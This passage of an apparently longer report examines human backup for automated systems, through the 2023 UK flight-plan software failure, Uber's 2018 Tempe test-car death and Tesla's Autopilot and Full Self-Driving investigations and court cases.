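If each machine is out of action 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are out at once only 0.01% of the time. But when a flight plan causes the first machine to fail, a backup running identical software is certain to fail too, so it gives no protection. The three speed probes on Air France 447 had a similar weakness, since the same ice could block them all.

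Different software in the backup might have prevented this. NATS uses different software in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that developing and checking a second program for flight plans would cost too much. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic provider that had one. A cheaper precaution would have been to keep the backup from receiving a plan that had just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have included this.

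### Sixty plans an hour

FPRSA-R typically handled 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter about 60 by hand. Staff normally corrected only the few plans that the software rejected, and the control centre at Swanwick, in southern England, had seven terminals for this. The Scottish centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but its staff had no training in entering whole plans. After the software failed, all the plans sent to Swanwick came out of a single printer, in a format that staff had to translate as they typed.

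The controllers' computers held another four hours of plans, but changes to flights' routes, heights and times had also stopped arriving automatically, so staff had to spend much of their time correcting data for aircraft already in the air. NATS told the panel that it would have needed to restrict traffic after about two hours, however many plans it had stored. Some of its staff had expected restrictions only towards the end of the four hours.

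Without restrictions, controllers would have had to identify each aircraft for which they had no flight data and enter its details while keeping the others apart. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:30 and 30 from 13:00. The limits delayed take-offs in and around Europe, so they could not stop transatlantic flights already on their way. Staff also exempted from the limits 365 flights that they judged they could handle safely.

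According to NATS's preliminary report (2023), once engineers had repaired FPRSA-R, it processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes. Staff entering plans manually at 60 an hour would have needed about two days to enter four hours' worth from a normal busy period.

### A late call to the manufacturer

NATS had four levels of engineering support, and staff worked through them in order. The first was the engineers on site, who each covered 50 to 60 systems. The second was specialists who each focused on about five systems. NATS scheduled the specialists to suit maintenance work rather than air traffic, so they were on call at home that day because it was a public holiday, although it was one of the busiest travel days of the year. The third level was NATS's design experts, and the fourth was the manufacturer.

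| Time | Technical response | Limit on flights per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8:59 | On-site engineer tries to restart the software | None |
| 9:06 | Team contacts the specialist at home | None |
| 10:12 | Specialist agrees to come in | None |
| 11:47 | Specialist arrives | 360 |
| 11:53 | Team contacts a design expert | 360 |
| 12:39 | Design expert calls the manufacturer | 60 |
| 12:58 | Manufacturer explains how to isolate the plan | 60 |
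| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes | 30 |

The specialist had first guided the on-site team remotely. Only someone with his qualifications could restart the hardware, so he drove to Swanwick through heavy traffic. The restarts then failed too, because the problem came from the connection with another system. A message switch sends plans to FPRSA-R and keeps each one in a queue until FPRSA-R confirms that it has processed the plan. FPRSA-R never sent this confirmation for the Paris plan, so whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the switch sent the plan again and FPRSA-R shut down again.

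Staff had set up a separate queue to hold flight plans back. It held only new arrivals, but staff believed it had stopped the switch from sending anything, so they ruled out a problem with a single plan and searched for more complex faults. Engineers at Frequentis Comsoft, which had built both systems, saw in the logs that one message kept arriving. They explained how to move it out of the way before they knew why it caused the error. Recovery took longer than necessary partly because engineers had started a server without the password database, so it could not verify the specialist's correct password.

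The panel also blamed poor documentation of how the systems connected and the fact that no one person was in charge of the whole response. NATS found that people had suggested calling in more expert help earlier, but the team had kept trying to fix the problem itself. NATS also acknowledged that its technical staff had little experience of unusual failures because its systems were usually reliable. Bainbridge made much the same argument about operators.

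Full recovery came 1 hour and 48 minutes after NATS called the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. If NATS had called at 10:12, when the specialist had run out of remote options, and recovery had taken just as long, it would have come at noon, before the stored plans ran out and before the tightest restrictions. This estimate may be optimistic, because Frequentis Comsoft said NATS's earlier work had helped it rule out several causes quickly.

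### Six hours of failure, days of disruption

NATS had forecast 7,536 flights in British airspace that day, but only 5,592 operated. The CAA estimated that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers, delays of more than three hours affected another 95,000, and shorter delays affected at least 300,000 more. Some passengers did not get home until the following weekend, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places and other flights were full.

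Airlines had to decide what to cancel without knowing how long the repair would take. Eurocontrol announced the restrictions at 10:45, more than two hours after the failure, and NATS held its first conference call with airlines and airports an hour later. Some regional airports heard the news from the BBC. By evening the airspace had spare capacity, but airlines had already cancelled many flights. At 20:30 Gatwick expected four arrivals an hour, compared with about 20 on a normal evening.

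The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, including about £65 million for airlines. Passengers could claim reasonable expenses but not the fixed compensation for delays, because the CAA considered the failure an "extraordinary circumstance" outside the airlines' control. Even expenses could be hard to recover. One woman stranded abroad with her child spent £900, and the airline offered her only the value of the original flight.

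The cost of the failure makes a larger manual backup harder to dismiss. NATS estimated that handling 80% of normal volume by hand would require about 200 more staff during the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year. It also argued that so much typing would introduce more errors and make flying less safe. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified a backup on that scale. The safety objection is serious, but the financial one is less clear. Five years of extra staff would have cost about £54 million, less than the failure did, but would have prevented only part of the damage.

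NATS would have paid for those staff itself, while most of the losses fell on others and NATS's penalty for the year's delays was only about £1.8 million. A weak human backup can make financial sense for the organisation that runs it, as in Gan and Gan's model of managers who let skills lapse.

### Was it safer to stop?

NATS defended the shutdown as the safe response, explaining in its preliminary report that safety-critical software must stop and wait for people when it cannot continue in a demonstrably safe way. If FPRSA-R had passed on a wrong route, a controller might have expected the aircraft in the wrong place. NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure, and the panel praised its staff for this.

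But the system could have set the Paris plan aside for someone to enter by hand and continued with the others, rather than stopping or sending controllers bad data. In its preliminary report, NATS conceded that removing the plan would have been better in this case. NATS later told the panel, however, that the software could not have sent the plan for manual handling, because the error stopped it from completing the necessary checks, and that it could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. Frequentis Comsoft added that losing a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. The panel still concluded that the system should have been able to isolate such a plan.

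New evidence arrived after the panel had finished its report. In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the original 2018 software in a simulator and gave it the same flight plan. The software sent the plan for manual handling and kept processing the other plans, which had supposedly been impossible. NATS had not known that this version checked for nonsensical results. The check had been in service for about three years when Frequentis Comsoft dropped it in 2021, while rewriting much of the code for a change to Scottish airspace.

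This greatly weakens NATS's defence. Shutting down completely might still be right if hundreds of plans failed at once, but software can count rejected plans and shut down when there are too many. The newer version left a small team to enter every plan by hand, when the older version would have given one of them a single extra plan to enter.

NATS acknowledged that the shutdown also moved some of the risk from the air to the ground. For example, some passengers with health conditions could not reach the medication in their suitcases.

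### What has changed

NATS immediately added filters to catch similar plans and installed a permanent software fix on the night of 18–19 September 2023. It also replaced its unreliable conference-call system and began preparing exercises for unusual failures.

The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to match engineering cover to air traffic, review how it checks suppliers' software and warn airlines earlier. It also wanted the CAA to strengthen NATS's financial incentives and to consider lost capacity, as well as safety, when choosing which systems to audit. The CAA had audited neither the 2018 software nor the 2021 rewrite, which it had thought unlikely to create significant safety risks.

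By March 2026, 32 of the recommendations were complete or part of normal practice, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026). The other two awaited more evidence from NATS. In June the CAA's *Addendum* (2026) closed them all. Some changes may still not be in force, because the CAA (2025) had a category for recommendations built into continuing oversight or long-term plans for legislation. The panel had asked for new laws on several points, including a power for the CAA to penalise airlines without going to court.

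FPRSA-R is due for replacement in 2030, 15 years later than NATS once planned. The panel warned that the staff who know the old system well will have retired by then.

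## Uber's 2018 test-car death in Tempe: a paid monitor who was not watching

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system made a mistake. The system kept driving at about 44 mph when it failed, unlike the British flight-plan software, which stopped and so made its failure obvious to staff. Vasquez could catch the error only by watching the road, and she was looking down.

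### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the approach from the car's data. The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, which left enough room to stop. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

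| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
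| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. This did more harm than the wrong labels themselves. Without the earlier positions, the software assumed that an unknown object was stationary and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, but each reclassification erased the positions that showed this.

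Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's observed movement, after consistently classifying them as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, there and elsewhere, and simulated them with motorised dummies in its operator training course.

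The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule stopped it from braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The rule applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a very abrupt start to the braking. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently.

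The most serious emergencies therefore got the weakest braking. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and let the braking build up faster. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking that way starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to a little over 20 mph, which pedestrians are far more likely to survive.

Volvo had built an emergency brake into the car, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brake controller had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its emergency brake on. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo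 assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by the British laboratory Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

Uber thus left the operator to handle the case its software handled worst, and no alert told her when the one-second pause began. The first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

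An attentive operator would probably still have saved Herzberg. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg 243 feet ahead, and full braking at any point in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The dashcam video shows her only in the last two seconds, but NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found that the streetlights lit the road much better than the video suggests. In a police test four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in from 637 feet, though he was travelling at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian.

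### What Vasquez was doing

An inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez's gaze throughout the trip. She looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road during the previous loop, lasted 26.5 seconds. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds.

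Records from a streaming service show that Vasquez's account was playing a television talent show from 9:16 pm, shortly before the car reached the public road, until 9:59. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). The camera footage could not settle this because the phone was out of view. Her eyes were off the road in both versions, but Uber would bear more of the blame if work messages had distracted her.

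### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the person in the driver's seat ideally called out cyclists, pedestrians and signs, and the other confirmed on a laptop whether the software had detected them. This arrangement provided a second pair of eyes and gave the driver a regular task, so a colleague would soon have noticed a lapse in the driver's attention.

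Uber then had one operator both monitor the car and log problems on a dashboard tablet. It told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. Some employees heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, although Uber denied that cost was a factor. By late 2017 its test cars were driving 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that companies normally use a lone operator only with more mature software. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, still used two, according to Fortune (2019).

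Supervision did not make up for the loss of the second operator. Uber's rules required operators to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and banned phone use. Managers could check the camera footage but rarely did, usually only after someone reported a possible breach. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage. Uber saw her as a good operator because she had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance award in late 2017.

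Even with these sparse checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It fired nine and retrained the others. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers showed him footage of himself still typing after the car had moved off, which he did not remember. He and another dismissed operator told Wired they would not have used their phones with a colleague in the car.

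Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to complain that operators were poorly trained and that cars had been damaged almost every other day in February. He asked the company to restore the second operator and said that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely.

### Why people stop watching

The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured the decline of attention in the 1940s, after the Royal Air Force became concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. He asked people to watch a pointer for two hours as it moved around a blank dial one step per second, and to press a key whenever it made an occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

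Mackworth's volunteers had no automated system to rely on, but participants did in a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, which the NTSB cites. They tracked a target and managed fuel in a flight simulation while an automatic system looked for faults in the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults it missed. When the system's reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82% of its failures. When its reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33%, and the gap appeared after roughly 20 minutes. People who had only the gauges to watch did very well in every condition. This suggests that the participants could still notice failures but had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more.

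Uber's operators had good reason to relax. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and on the night of the crash the car had prompted her to take over only once, more than 19 minutes earlier. Operators told Wired that it had been easier to concentrate when the cars made frequent, dramatic mistakes. Google had seen the same problem in 2013, when it let employees commute in its prototypes on condition that they watched the road. The employees typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to build cars that would not need a driver to watch the road.

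The experiments explain why people miss things even when they are trying to watch, but they are less useful for explaining why an operator would stream a television show at work. The NTSB nonetheless called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", its term for the poor monitoring that develops when a system seldom fails. Visual Expert, a site that analyses accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then naming the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause.

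The two judgments do not contradict each other. Vasquez was negligent in the ordinary sense because she broke a rule that she knew and that most people could follow, and an operator who followed it would probably have seen Herzberg. But Uber was relying on hundreds of operators who worked alone on repetitive loops, often at night, with almost nobody checking on them, and it had already caught 18 of them using phones. It could have predicted that an operator would eventually be looking away when the software failed, even though it could not have known which one.

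### The courts

Prosecutors considered Uber's criminal liability first. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She returned the case and advised the police to have an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

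In 2020 Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on three years of supervised probation. The order left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that without a second employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

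To convict Vasquez of negligent homicide, the state would have had to prove that her negligence caused the death. She instead pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not any harm follows. Because of the plea, no jury weighed her inattention against the suppressed braking, the disabled Volvo system or the missing colleague. The case shows that prosecutors can hold a safety operator criminally liable, but it does little to show how a court would divide responsibility for a death.

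### Was Vasquez a "moral crumple zone"?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person can similarly absorb blame when a complex automated system fails. Responsibility may fall on the nearest operator, who had little control over the system's behaviour, while the technology and its makers keep their reputation. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column by John Naughton, puts Uber's safety driver and the Air France 447 pilots in this position. The Arizona outcome fits the idea well, since the only person convicted was the lowest-ranking one involved. Safety advocates quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) had objected to this when prosecutors brought the charge.

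According to Newsday, prosecutor Tiffany Brady replied at the sentencing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Vasquez had completed a three-week course that covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and she was paid specifically to monitor the car, unlike an owner who supervises a driver-assistance system. She also had more control than Elish's term implies. She could have disengaged Uber's software at once by braking or turning the wheel, whereas the 737 MAX pilots had to work out which system was pushing the nose down and how to stop it.

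This reply refutes the claim that Vasquez was merely a scapegoat, but it doesn't justify holding her alone responsible, because she controlled only the car. She had no say in the one-second pause, the missing alert or the decision to send her out alone. Uber made those choices, and Vasquez did not become responsible for them by accepting a duty to watch. Polk may have had good legal reasons for clearing the company, since corporate homicide is hard to prove, but the public never learned them.

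### Two operators again, and little proof

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. When the company resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it had changed almost everything the NTSB criticised. It kept Volvo's emergency brake switched on, after moving its own radars to another frequency. The software now kept a record of an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing the road anywhere. Each car had two operators again, with a four-hour limit on time in the driver's seat. A new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

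Pennsylvania had no guidance for testing automated cars before the crash but issued some in July 2018. It asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator extra training. Participation was voluntary, but by the time of the NTSB's report, all six companies testing in the state had applied for permits and were using two operators. Arizona had changed nothing by then, so another company could still have tested there as Uber had. The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety reports from companies testing automated cars and to assess them. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California.

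The best evidence that the changes after the crash helped is a simulation in which Uber replayed it with its September 2018 software. The software identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, but Uber ran this test itself, on a case its engineers had studied closely. The evidence on operators is weaker. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so a clean record there would show little about safety on busy roads at 45 mph. The NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether any state's rules made testing safer.

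Counting deaths would not settle the question either. American drivers are involved in roughly one road death per 90 million miles, and Uber would have needed about 20 years to drive that far even at its 2017 pace. The new cameras could provide a quicker measure by recording how often operators looked away with and without a colleague beside them. The NTSB's report does not include those figures. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another self-driving company.

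## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving: the customer as the backup

Tesla sells cars that steer, accelerate and brake for themselves, and relies on the customer to catch the cars' mistakes. The customer has much the same job as Uber's operator in Tempe, but without pay, a training course or a limit on hours. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has spent years investigating how well customers do this job, and a Florida jury has awarded damages over one failure.

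### What the systems do and how they check the driver

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, so it can often complete a whole trip. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name in 2024.

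Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both level 2 systems because the driver has to catch whatever they miss. Even if FSD drives for a month without needing a correction, it is still level 2 and the driver still has to monitor it.

For years, Tesla's main check on the driver was a sensor that measured torque, the slight twist that a resting hand applies to the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the car showed a message, then sounded an alert and eventually slowed down. Tesla added a lockout after a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. Under this lockout, which NHTSA described as a "strike out" strategy, drivers who ignored the warnings could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. NHTSA closed its investigation of the crash without identifying a defect trend.

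Torque is weak evidence of attention. Some owners hung weights on the wheel to imitate a hand, and a person with one hand on it can still be reading a phone. In 2021 Tesla began using a camera above the mirror to monitor where the driver was looking. Newer versions of FSD rely mainly on this camera and issue fewer prompts to hold the wheel if the driver's eyes are on the road. Repeated lapses can now lock a driver out of the system for days. A camera is a better check than torque, but it cannot detect whether a driver who is facing the road is paying attention to it.

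### Names and promises

Tesla's manuals make the driver responsible at all times, but its product names and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have suggested otherwise. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis by 2020. In December 2025, according to EVMagz, he said the latest FSD update allowed texting in some driving situations. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving, even with a level 2 system engaged.

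The regulator NHTSA wrote in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that the word "Autopilot" "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". Other car makers tend to use words such as "assist" or "team". NHTSA said the name may lead drivers to trust the system too much, but it did not measure this effect, and drivers also see frequent reminders on the screen. California's motor vehicle regulator threatened to suspend Tesla's sales over its marketing of Autopilot. Tesla avoided the suspension in early 2026 by changing the marketing.

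### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating in 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot kept hitting parked emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported the early findings. In the crashes with video, a driver should have been able to see the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the crash, much too late for the driver to take over effectively. Many of the drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still did nothing.

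The NHTSA investigation, EA22002, grew to cover 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

For 109 of these frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

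| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. NHTSA could also determine how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, which suggests the requirements were too easy to meet.

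Another 111 crashes involved drivers who seem to have taken over the steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. In the rival systems NHTSA tested, lane-keeping paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

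The files don't give a crash rate for Autopilot, because they cover drivers who failed to react, while drivers who looked up and braked in time usually left no record. They do show that the failures followed a pattern Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

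Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The company accepted that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The remedy was a software update with larger warnings, stricter checks near traffic lights and away from motorways, and suspensions for repeated lapses. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had also crashed and the agency's early tests had raised concerns.

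### How long a takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeovers in a driving simulator. The participant lets the car drive, often while reading or playing a game, until something such as a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. In most studies, the car sounds or displays an alert. Researchers measure the time from the alert, or from when the hazard appears if there is no alert, until the participant brakes, steers or presses a button.

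Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation describes how much the averages varied, so it cannot be used to work out how many individual drivers would need more than five seconds.

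Holding a phone or tablet had one of the largest effects. In studies that compared the two conditions directly, it added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, compared with 0.29 seconds for a visual task that left the hands free. People also took over about a second faster on their second attempt. Most of the studies tested each person more than once, but an owner whose car has not made a serious mistake for months is more like a participant on the first attempt. The level 2 conditions had a lower mean takeover time, 2.14 seconds, partly because those participants were supposed to be watching the road.

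At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres every second. The table shows how far it travels before the driver acts and before it stops, assuming the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared.

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.14 seconds (mean, level 2) | 67 m | 137 m |
| 2.72 seconds (mean, all conditions) | 85 m | 155 m |
| 3.61 seconds (mean, handheld device) | 113 m | 183 m |
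| 10 seconds | 313 m | 383 m |

A driver with the overall mean time would therefore need 155 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle, about five seconds of travel at 70 mph. More than half of the drivers in NHTSA's 109 crashes had at least that long, and many were going more slowly. A typical participant in these experiments could have stopped in time or at least slowed considerably.

The mean takeover time is a poor guide to safety because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Suppose the car gives its driver five seconds to take over. If everyone in one group takes three seconds, nobody crashes. In another group, 95% take two seconds and 5% take 12, because they are asleep or searching for something on the floor. The second group has the lower mean, 2.5 seconds, but one driver in 20 crashes.

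Zhang and colleagues make the same point and warn that their results cannot show how much time is safe. Conditions with slower mean times also had more variable times (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives some indication of how slow the slowest responses were. But the averages exclude participants who never responded, who would be the most likely to die on a real road. Almost all the studies used simulators, where nobody gets hurt and few people fall asleep.

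Drivers can take over quickly but badly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, less stable lane position and somewhat more crashes. Drivers probably react fastest in the most dangerous situations, so this does not mean that reacting slowly is safer. But a driver who touches the brake after two seconds has not necessarily understood the situation by then.

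### Full Self-Driving in glare and at red lights

NHTSA's main FSD investigation concerns what happens when the cameras have a poor view of the road. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, leaving FSD to rely on cameras alone. To compensate, the company developed software meant to detect when glare, dust or fog had degraded the picture and warn the driver.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its inquiry into this software to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it can seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either failed to detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. According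 to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

A driver can see through some glare that blinds a camera, and has no way to see what the camera sees. Tesla could still argue that a level 2 driver needs no warning, because the driver can see the glare too and has to watch the road anyway under the SAE standard. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

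A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, covers traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. NHTSA began with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. By December the count had passed 80, according to EVMagz. Several of the original cases happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla said it had already dealt with the problem. Tesla asked for more time to answer NHTSA's questions, partly because it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA granted the extension (NHTSA, 2026).

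FSD is hard for a driver to supervise at red lights. If it normally brakes late but safely, the driver cannot tell that it has missed a light until it should already be slowing down. Drivers can stay safe by always braking before that point, but then they get little benefit from the system, and if they wait to see what the car will do, they lose some of the time they need to stop.

More deaths followed in 2026. In June a Model 3 hit a house in Harris County, Texas, and killed a resident. The driver told deputies he had been using a driver-assistance system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) describes a crash on Route 55 in New Jersey that killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. In November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three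 more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found further deaths in federal records.

Manufacturers have to report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so "engaged" crashes in these records can include ones where the driver had already taken over or another road user caused the collision. The public usually cannot check what happened, because Tesla has the details redacted. NHTSA also has trouble counting FSD crashes. Tesla told the agency that limits in the company's data and labelling had prevented a uniform search for them, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

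### Benavides v. Tesla

Because the Uber case in Arizona ended in a plea deal, no jury had to divide the blame between a distracted person and the company behind the automation. A Miami jury did so in August 2025, over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot there on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was badly injured.

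McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible and that no car could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, done too little to keep them attentive, and oversold what the system could do. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

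The jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share $42.6 million. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), that share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and discourage similar conduct, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had earlier turned down a $60 million settlement, Electrek (2026) reports.

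The jury divided the fault, treating both McGee's negligence and Tesla's design as causes of the same death, which is more realistic than choosing between them. Another jury might have chosen quite different percentages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, ruling that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal).

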